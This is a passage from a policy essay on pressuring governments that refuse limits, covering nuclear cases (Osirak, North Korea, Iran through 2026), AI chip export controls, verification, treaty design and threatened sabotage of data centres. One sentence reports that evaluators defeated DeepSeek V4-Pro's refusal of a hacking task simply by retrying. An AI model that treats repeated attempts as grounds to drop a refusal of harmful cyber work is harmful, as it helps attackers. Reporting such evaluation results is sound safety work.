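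Taiwan also shows how much a judgement of success or failure depends on when the researcher stops following the case. Pape records the American pressure of 1976 as a failure, because Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and then carried on. But Taiwan abandoned its weapons programme in 1988, under further American pressure.

The list of sanctions would look the same if the 16 governments in the example had never wanted the weapon and the threat had achieved nothing, so Miller needs evidence from outside that list. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. In data for 1950 to 2000, states that depended on the United States also became less likely to pursue the bomb once the sanctions policy was in place.

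The timing alone would not be convincing, because most of the world also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in those decades. The pattern among dependent states is better evidence, though many also had American protection and so less need for their own bomb. Scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum on international security, mostly found the case for sanctions persuasive. If they are right, the threat of sanctions works best on a state that has not yet started a weapons program and depends on whoever makes the threat, but it offers no way to restrain the United States itself.

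### When governments bomb

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen government attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had other causes. Before 2025, Israel had carried out two surprise raids, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

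*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were much more likely between states with a history of violent conflict. According to FORRT, a project that tracks replications, another team reran the same data and code and got the same estimate, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation. Fuhrmann notes that the states without nuclear weapons that were struck were all non-democracies, although democracies such as Australia, France and India had built or considered nuclear weapons. Some governments considered attacking democracies. In 1967 Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site, and in 1984 Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear installations.

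In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that neither the risk of retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation deters attackers. Individual cases suggest this is too strong. India's prime minister approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and fear of condemnation was one reason India never attacked. Because the dataset includes attacks that governments only considered, it may group a government that backed out of an attack with one that carried it out.

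In *Attacking the Atom*, the same two scholars, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), studied whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the targets' nuclear programmes. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for instance, the United States did not bomb some Iraqi facilities because it had not found them. Attacks caused the most delay when they came long before the target could build a bomb, which is also when an attacker has the weakest legal justification.

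#### Did the Osirak raid speed Iraq up?

Iraq came closer to building a nuclear bomb after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor, a raid long seen as the model of a successful strike. France had supplied the reactor for civilian use, and international inspectors monitored it. Three decades later, *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) reassessed the raid using new Iraqi sources. Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid, and the study, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes the country's efforts as "both directionless and disorganized". Afterwards, Saddam Hussein's government set up a secret programme. It had to use a slower and harder technical route and wasted a lot of effort, but by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

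Ten weeks after the raid, American analysts judged in a State Department assessment that the bombing had caused a temporary setback but might have increased Iraq's interest in a weapon (quoted in The Independent, 2021).

It is harder to know what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Saddam was at war with Iran and wanted to lead the Arab world, so he might have started a weapons programme anyway. Some of the evidence comes from Iraqi scientists, who may prefer to remember their work as a response to an attack. Still, the raid clearly did not end the problem. That took a much larger war, followed by years of intrusive inspections.

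Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that is partway there could either give up or rebuild. A country that already knows how to make bomb material can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent, so an attack may lead it to build a bomb sooner. The brief gives Iran as an example of this last case.

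### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and asked for wider access, it announced in 1993 that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision. The United States seriously considered bombing the main nuclear site at Yongbyon in 1994. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that American officials were "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Fuhrmann reports that they held back partly because of the likely military losses. Much of Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery.

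The two governments made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the freeze lasted about eight years. Braut-Hegghammer takes this as a sign that engagement works better than isolation. Engagement worked for plutonium, but North Korea was secretly looking for a way to enrich uranium during the freeze. The deal broke down in 2002, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, and it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

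North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by September 2017. The UN Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each one, and by the end of 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's main exports and capped its oil imports. None of this made North Korea give up its weapons. Hufbauer and colleagues had given part of the reason ten years earlier. The United States had already cut off nearly all commerce with North Korea, so it had little left to withhold, while China and South Korea did not want to impose harsh sanctions of their own. In Miller's terms, North Korea was one of the isolated states that US threats were never likely to deter.

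China and Russia then weakened the sanctions further by protecting North Korea. Both had voted for the measures of 2006 to 2017, but in May 2022 they vetoed new ones. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored violations. By then Russia was buying missiles from North Korea, the state it was supposed to help punish, and firing them at Ukraine. Hufbauer and colleagues call countries that help a target of sanctions "black knights". In their data, sanctions episodes with a black knight last more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for the rest.

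### Iran up to November 2026

Iran's case combines sanctions, a negotiated deal, bombing and the killing of a head of state. The dispute is about uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep only a small stock of it and accept close inspection. In return, the powers lifted many of their sanctions. Those sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half, which probably helped persuade it to negotiate. But the powers also compromised by letting Iran continue enrichment, which the Security Council had ordered it to stop.

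President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The first country to abandon the deal was therefore a democracy, and it faced no penalty. A contributor to an ISSF discussion cites the exit as evidence that presidents are tempted to drop commitments made by the other political party. The exit also makes later American threats less effective, because a government has little reason to give in to sanctions if it expects the next president to bring them back anyway.

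Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it restricted inspectors' access and started enriching to 60%. On 12 June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, 2026). Israel attacked the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The United States joined the war on 22 June, and its targets included the underground plant at Fordow. The war lasted 12 days. Soon afterwards Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

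#### A penalty that nobody could veto

In late September 2025 the UN sanctions on Iran that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force, even though Russia and China opposed them. The deal's negotiators had made sure that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning. If any party formally complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August.

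This is one of the few mechanisms that have got around the veto in practice, but Russia and China had to agree to it in advance, and it was due to expire that October. Both countries, which are among Iran's most important partners, also refused to recognize the result, so the sanctions are much weaker than they look on paper.

#### The 2026 war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, and hit Revolutionary Guard command centres, air defences, missile launch sites and airfields, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

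The regime did not collapse, although it had also faced mass protests in January. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became Supreme Leader, and the Revolutionary Guard, the parliament and the foreign ministry carried on. The change of leader did not make Iran more willing to comply. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026) cites a report by Fars, a news agency close to the Guard, in which the new leader calls for faster technological progress, including in the nuclear field, and gives the two wars as the reason.

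Diplomacy nearly produced a compromise. In June 2026 the United States and Iran were working on a deal in which Iran's main concession would have been to give up or dilute its uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* (2026). By early September they were exchanging fire again. The United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in one week, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

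On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, and new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes on the Security Council. Iran's foreign ministry replied that any non-compliance was a result of the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). That is a fair account of why inspectors are excluded from the bombed sites, since the exclusion began with the war, but it does not explain the older dispute over traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The board had already found Iran in breach over those traces before the attacks began.

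#### What the strikes gained and what they cost

The clearest gain is the damage to Iran's ability to enrich uranium. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Jerusalem Post's analysis estimates that the old sites have no centrifuges left to monitor, or almost none. Rebuilding on that scale would take years and be hard to hide from spies. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb since the strikes.

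Much of the cost is in knowledge.

| | Just before the June 2025 strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known enrichment plants | Three in operation | All three destroyed or badly damaged |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg, by the IAEA's estimate | Unverified since the strikes |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared by Iran, first inspection arranged | IAEA does not know exactly where it is or what it contains |
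| Inspections | Enrichment sites still open to inspectors, with limits since 2021 | Only the Bushehr power station |
| Supreme Leader | Ali Khamenei | Mojtaba Khamenei |

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that the 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Some of it may be under rubble. Radio Farda (2026), a Persian-language broadcaster, reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg survived in tunnels at Isfahan and at the Natanz site. At the same ratio, that would be enough for four or five bombs. Enriching 60% uranium to weapons grade takes far fewer centrifuges than starting from natural uranium, so a fairly small hidden plant could do it.

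Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. By November 2026, inspectors had not seen this stockpile for about 17 months. The strikes greatly lengthened the delay before others would notice a breach involving it (L in the repeated game). Spying by the attackers may have shortened that delay somewhat, but intelligence agencies can be badly wrong about weapons, as they were about Iraq in 2003.

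Whether destroying the plants was worth losing sight of the uranium depends on what Iran would otherwise have done. If Iran was about to build a bomb, the trade may have been reasonable. If it was content to stay just short of one, the strikes gave its leaders a better reason to go further and removed inspectors who could have raised the alarm. Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq is a reason to be cautious about judging early, since the effects of the Osirak raid took a decade to become clear.

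Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that what inspectors learn must stay confidential. The four Western powers on the board call this stonewalling. It may well be, but it is also the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which an inspector who can confirm what is in a building has also learned where to aim an attack. Iran told the agency about its Isfahan plant in June 2025, for example, and inspectors arranged to visit on what turned out to be the day the bombing began, so they cancelled the trip. The agency still "does not know" the plant's exact location, according to its latest report, quoted in International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear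 Plant* (2026).

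## What could other states do to a government that refuses limits on AI?

The most developed way to put pressure on such a government is to restrict its access to chips. Training a powerful AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds them data very quickly, and nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies and one American one. A government that wants to keep chips from a rival therefore needs help from only a few other governments.

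### What Washington withholds from China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2024 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

As of November 2026, the best chip that exporters can get a licence to sell to China is Nvidia's H200, which dates from 2024. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse such applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review instead. China then limited the imports itself. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips that each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia's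 interim chief executive said that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. Since 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But it could generally rent the same chips from a foreign owner. BIS (2026) announced a rule against such rentals in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

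The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use for comparison, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

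The rule changed how companies behaved within weeks. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Export controls put pressure on companies with something to lose, much as the threat of detention did on oil tanker operators.

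### How short of chips is China?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output will have the same computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia's the same as 23 million, so Huawei's total will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Satellite pictures support the same conclusion. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. From the cooling units visible outside, they worked out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which chips would fill them. They estimated that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.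 That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or about 12% at the top of the range.

China has more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of that power, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland under the new licences.

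Nanos and colleagues think that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, over five times the capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger. Part of their evidence is that the servers China records importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times those Taiwan records exporting to China. The two countries count goods that pass through a third country differently, and the category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which fits AI servers much better than ordinary ones. The exact total is uncertain, but it would be hard to explain all of this evidence if no restricted chips had reached China.

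American models lead Chinese ones by only about seven months despite China's shortage of chips, according to figures used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. Denying China chips has probably slowed it, but clearly hasn't stopped it from developing advanced models, partly because it can smuggle or rent chips, and partly because better algorithms and open-weight models make a lead in hardware matter less.

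The chip controls are also badly designed as a punishment, because Washington has not offered to lift them in return for any Chinese limit on AI. In the repeated game, the payoffs were T = 5 for cheating, R = 3 for keeping the rule and P = 1 for being punished, and the rule could survive a delay of up to six periods before the others responded. If China loses 1 unit to the controls whatever it does, the payoffs become 4, 2 and 0, and the longest delay the rule can survive is still six periods. If China lost that unit only after breaking the rule, P alone would fall to 0, and the rule could survive a delay of up to eight periods.

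Unconditional denial can also work if it reduces the gain from cheating, since a state with few chips can't build much that is forbidden. If T alone fell to 4, the rule could survive a delay of ten periods. On these numbers, limiting what a state can build is more effective than punishing it afterwards.

### Does denial speed up substitution?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls help create the industry that will make them useless. When Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei gains customers, revenue and practice. James reports that Chinese-made chips had already taken over much of the Chinese market by the time Nvidia's H200s arrived. Chinese chips have also begun to run popular models and are starting to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

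The usual reply is that Huawei is too far behind Nvidia for this to matter soon. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase in production would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output, although Nvidia's output will also have grown by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* seems to exaggerate Huawei's lag. The paper calls closing the gap "virtually impossible" and claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

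Epoch AI's own argument is more convincing because it is about what Huawei needs in order to expand. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own before 2030. High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter constraint for now. Huawei relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory in 2025 and 2026. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

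So the objection is stronger against some controls than others. A ban on chips gives Huawei a protected market, but a ban on chipmaking machines and memory limits how much Huawei can make for that market. Washington uses both, and together they probably slow China's switch to domestic chips. Selling more chips would probably not end China's drive for self-sufficiency. China was developing its own chips years before the AI boom, and Beijing rationed the H200 even after Washington agreed to sell it.

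The critics may still be right in the long run. If China could make its own lithography machines and memory, other states would permanently lose the ability to pressure it by restricting its access to chips. Any government that hopes to trade access to chips for limits on AI probably has until some time in the 2030s to do so.

### What inspectors could find out

Other states can do some verification by satellite, without the government's permission. In satellite pictures of a site at Horinger, Cottier and Bye could tell that one group of buildings was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, because it had far fewer cooling towers than others that looked almost identical. Blurred fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that some buildings were running. But their highest estimate of the site's computing power is about four times their lowest, and satellite pictures can't show what the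 chips are computing.

Chip tracking would narrow the range by recording where each chip is and who owns it. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips, at the US government's request. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them during the audit. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Counting a single customer's chips took a lot of work even for the company that made them.

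Tracking new chips would be easier, because so few factories make them. But old chips matter too, since a government needs only enough of them for one secret project. TSMC's records also couldn't help track the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, because only China could supply those records.

Inspectors have to get inside a site to learn what its chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving them continuous physical access to large sites and forbidding more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The chip limit is low enough that reaching this threshold at an uninspected site would take years. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed for typical training, 16 of them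 would need roughly five years.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft | 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years |
| US licence threshold for rented computing | About 760 | About 5 weeks | About 10 years |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | About 9 hours | About 5 weeks |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | About 40 minutes | About 3 days |

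A hidden cluster of 16 chips would hardly matter, but a government that expelled the inspectors from a site like Horinger could exceed the limit the same day. Inspecting large sites can reveal a breach but leaves other states little time to respond. In practice they would have longer than the table suggests, because one run at 10^24 FLOP is not dangerous in itself (several models from 2025 used more), and a serious attempt at much stronger AI would take many experiments.

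Hardware-based guarantees might let states respond faster. A chip could send a signed record of the software it is running (remote attestation), or it could stop working unless it regularly received permission. Finke mentions proposals in which the members of an agreement would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt a violator by withholding a key. Members could then enforce the agreement immediately and without bombing.

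It doesn't exist yet, and Finke's own analysis assumes it won't. Scher and colleagues say remote attestation and similar tools are at an early stage. They also think owners could probably get around these tools unless inspectors knew where the chips were, which is one reason they start with people on site.

Inspections and hardware guarantees depend on the host government's consent. It would have to let foreigners into its most sensitive buildings, or install a switch in its own computers that a rival could operate. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in one of its chips, so Beijing would be unlikely to trust such a switch in American hardware. Washington would be unlikely to trust one from Huawei either. Without consent, other states have to monitor the government through satellites, spies, sellers' records and whistleblowers.

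### A coalition led by the United States and China

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to combine these levers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it would be safe to do so, which could take decades.

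Under the agreement, developers need approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and may not carry out runs above 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times the upper limit, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, about five times. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They would also restrict research on better algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

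Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council and would try to bring in every other country. Members would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for states that stayed out. They could also offer these states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or impose economic sanctions on them. If a state inside or outside the agreement still worked towards superintelligence, an article on protective actions would allow members to use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. These could plausibly include sabotage or military strikes, so governments that joined would be accepting in advance measures that governments have so far used against nuclear programmes without any agreed rules.

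Refusing to sell them advanced chips would probably work against most countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped developing more advanced AI, the next developer would take a couple of years to catch up. It would need advanced chips during that time, and the United States and China, which design most of them, would be refusing to sell.

The plan is much less useful if the refusing state is one of the two leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If either government left, the other would have to enforce the agreement against it. The draft also lets existing chips keep running so that people can keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could therefore break out of the agreement quickly, whereas rebuilding the industry from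 nothing might take a decade or more.

They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to anything like this. They hope that leaders who understood the danger would act. That may be right, but the agreement still requires the two most important governments to want it first.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, assume instead that rivals will not trust each other. They expect that if one state tried to dominate through AI, others would sabotage its efforts, and that fear of this can hold every state back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened actions escalate from spying to covert sabotage of a project, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks on data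 centres. States would make this escalation ladder known in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This is one of the few measures that could work against the country that leads in AI, because a rival could use it without that country's consent and even if that country didn't depend on imports. It might also address the problem of a decisive lead, since the rival would act while the project was still under way.

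Critics such as Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubt that a state could tell in time when to act against a rival. Suppose a rival bids for dominance in 5% of years, and intelligence agencies detect 80% of those bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. In a hundred years they would raise about four true alarms and nine or ten false ones, so about 70% of alarms would be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would mostly hit ordinary data centres, but if it waited for certainty it might be too late to stop a real bid.

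Supporters of MAIM can answer that the largest projects are hard to hide because they need enormous buildings and thousands of employees. The Horinger study supports the point about buildings, but it gives less support to the harder claim that other states can tell whether a known site is training a decisive model or running a chatbot.

The other main criticism concerns escalation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the RAND Corporation, raise it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Threats to use the lower rungs of the ladder are believable, but carrying them out may achieve little. Based on the figures in the table above, Colossus 2 could repeat a ruined training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days after its operators noticed the damage. The upper rungs would do more harm to the project, but threats to use them may be less believable because that would mean attacking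 the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

After the bombing of Iran began, inspectors lost track of the country's most dangerous nuclear material. A government that expected sabotage of its AI projects would have good reason to scatter its chips, bury its data centres and turn inspectors away. MAIM could therefore make other ways of constraining that government harder to use, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the shared danger would push rivals towards more openness.

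None of this would help with a government that refused a more modest norm, such as safety testing, because no state is likely to sabotage a data centre over a skipped test.

### Offering something in return

Governments can also make accepting the limits more attractive. Countries with nuclear reactors tried this by offering peaceful nuclear technology to others, but it sometimes backfired. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

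Rented AI computing power is easier to take back than a donated reactor, because the supplier can keep the chips at home and end the service after a breach. The remote access that Washington has just restricted would therefore make a good incentive.

It is harder to find something to offer a great power. Looser chip controls would be the obvious offer to China, but Beijing's caution about the H200 suggests it does not want to depend on chips that Washington could cut off again. The American exit from the Iran deal gives China another reason to distrust such an offer. China might value a limit on American AI more than looser chip controls, and the United States might likewise value a limit on Chinese AI.

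A government might accept a limit only when named rivals have accepted it too, so that it need not fear being the only one to stop. But this gives each named country a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 listed states, and it has not entered into force because several of them have not ratified it.

#### A way out

An exit clause might persuade a reluctant government to join. Under international law, a state usually can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they did. A government that is unsure about the dangers of AI may refuse a commitment it can't leave. An exit clause would also ease Fearon's bargaining problem, because unfavorable terms matter less to a state that won't be bound by them for decades.

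Finke examines how such a clause could work for a limit on training compute that China and the members of NATO have signed. Finke assumes that signatories can't switch off one another's projects and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties surveyed in the paper sets criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early.

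Finke recommends a limit that lasts for a fixed period. A new organization, founded at the start, would set the conditions under which AI development could safely go further. A state could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. Nobody can dispute when a fixed period ends, but companies that expect the limit to lapse would spend the last years preparing for a burst of development.

Finke proposes four months' notice for early withdrawal, in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the signatories and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If the notice period were longer, the signatories could still be waiting to leave when the outsider switched on its machines.

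A four-month notice period is fairly short. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites had longer ones. The right length depends on who is leaving. A short period reassures a government that fears being trapped, but it gives the others little time if that government leaves to race ahead, especially since it could start training on existing chips as soon as the four months ended. Continued inspection during the notice period would help, because the others would at least know whether it had started training early.

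Exit clauses also cause disputes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw over extraordinary events, but the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea has not returned. An exit clause is therefore most useful for attracting undecided governments and has little effect on one that has already decided.

### Small states, chip-poor powers and the leader

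The same lever can be strong against one country and nearly useless against another.

| Lever | Small state with few chips | Great power short of chips | Country that leads in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Strong while the suppliers agree | Slows it down; weakens as its own industry grows | Weak; the suppliers need its market and protection |
| Verification | Others can make it a condition of access | Satellites show large sites; the rest needs consent | The same |
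| Coalition and sanctions | Strong unless a patron helps | Weak; it can retaliate and may have a UN veto | Weak for the same reasons |
| Threatened sabotage | Possible, though it may drive the project underground | Very risky if it has nuclear weapons | Very risky; only another great power could try |
| Inducements | Computing power, security, technical help | Eased controls, if it trusts them; limits on the leader | Mainly limits on its rivals |

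A small state that wants to train powerful models has to import or rent its chips, so it depends on others in much the same way as the governments that Miller found easiest to deter. The main risk is that a great power will protect it, as Russia and China have protected North Korea. Malaysia and Singapore are in a different position because they host foreign data centres with large numbers of advanced chips. Washington can pressure the companies that own those chips without persuading either government.

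China is a great power that is short of chips. Other states can make its AI projects slower and more expensive by denying it chips, but China can make some itself, veto UN sanctions and retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers around the world need. China and the United States then suspended some of their trade controls for a year. China's chip shortage gives it one reason to welcome a shared limit on AI, which would also hold back the United States, a rival that can build much faster. For the same reason, American officials may suspect that China would sign mainly to catch up.

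The United States is the hardest country to constrain. In theory it has a weak point, since Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan, and those factories rely on Dutch machines. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally, so neither seems likely to cut off American companies over a limit on training compute. China could threaten to restrict rare earth exports again or resort to sabotage, at considerable risk to itself. Otherwise, the best that other governments can offer Washington is a limit that it trusts China to keep.

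## Does the spread of AI make refusing states harder to constrain?

Most ways to pressure a refusing state rely on scarcity. Export controls work because few companies can make advanced chips, and inspectors may be able to monitor the largest training runs because few sites can host them. As AI spreads, chips, models and expertise become less scarce, so a state that refuses a norm may find other sources for what its suppliers withhold, or manage without it.

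### How AI reaches another state

The easiest way for a government to get a powerful model is to download one. Once a developer has published a model's trained parameters, or weights, nobody can recall it. A model's safeguards are also easy to defeat. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

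Closed models can spread too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. If closed models are of similar size, a thief could copy one onto a portable hard drive. A developer can also imitate a closed model without stealing it through distillation, which means collecting large numbers of the model's answers and training a cheaper model on them.

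Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries. Barnett worries that some would move to states that refuse to cooperate, though a government that recruited many of the best for a secret project might have trouble hiding it.

Chips are spreading as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents and estimates that OpenAI was using only 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If governments lost track of 1% of the 20 million, the missing chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Their owners would first have to connect them, which is hard when the chips are scattered, but researchers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

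### How long a limit on training lasts

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, and that a certain model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of r every year, a developer can train an equally capable model within the limit after t years, where:

**t = log(10^26 / 10^24) / log(r)**

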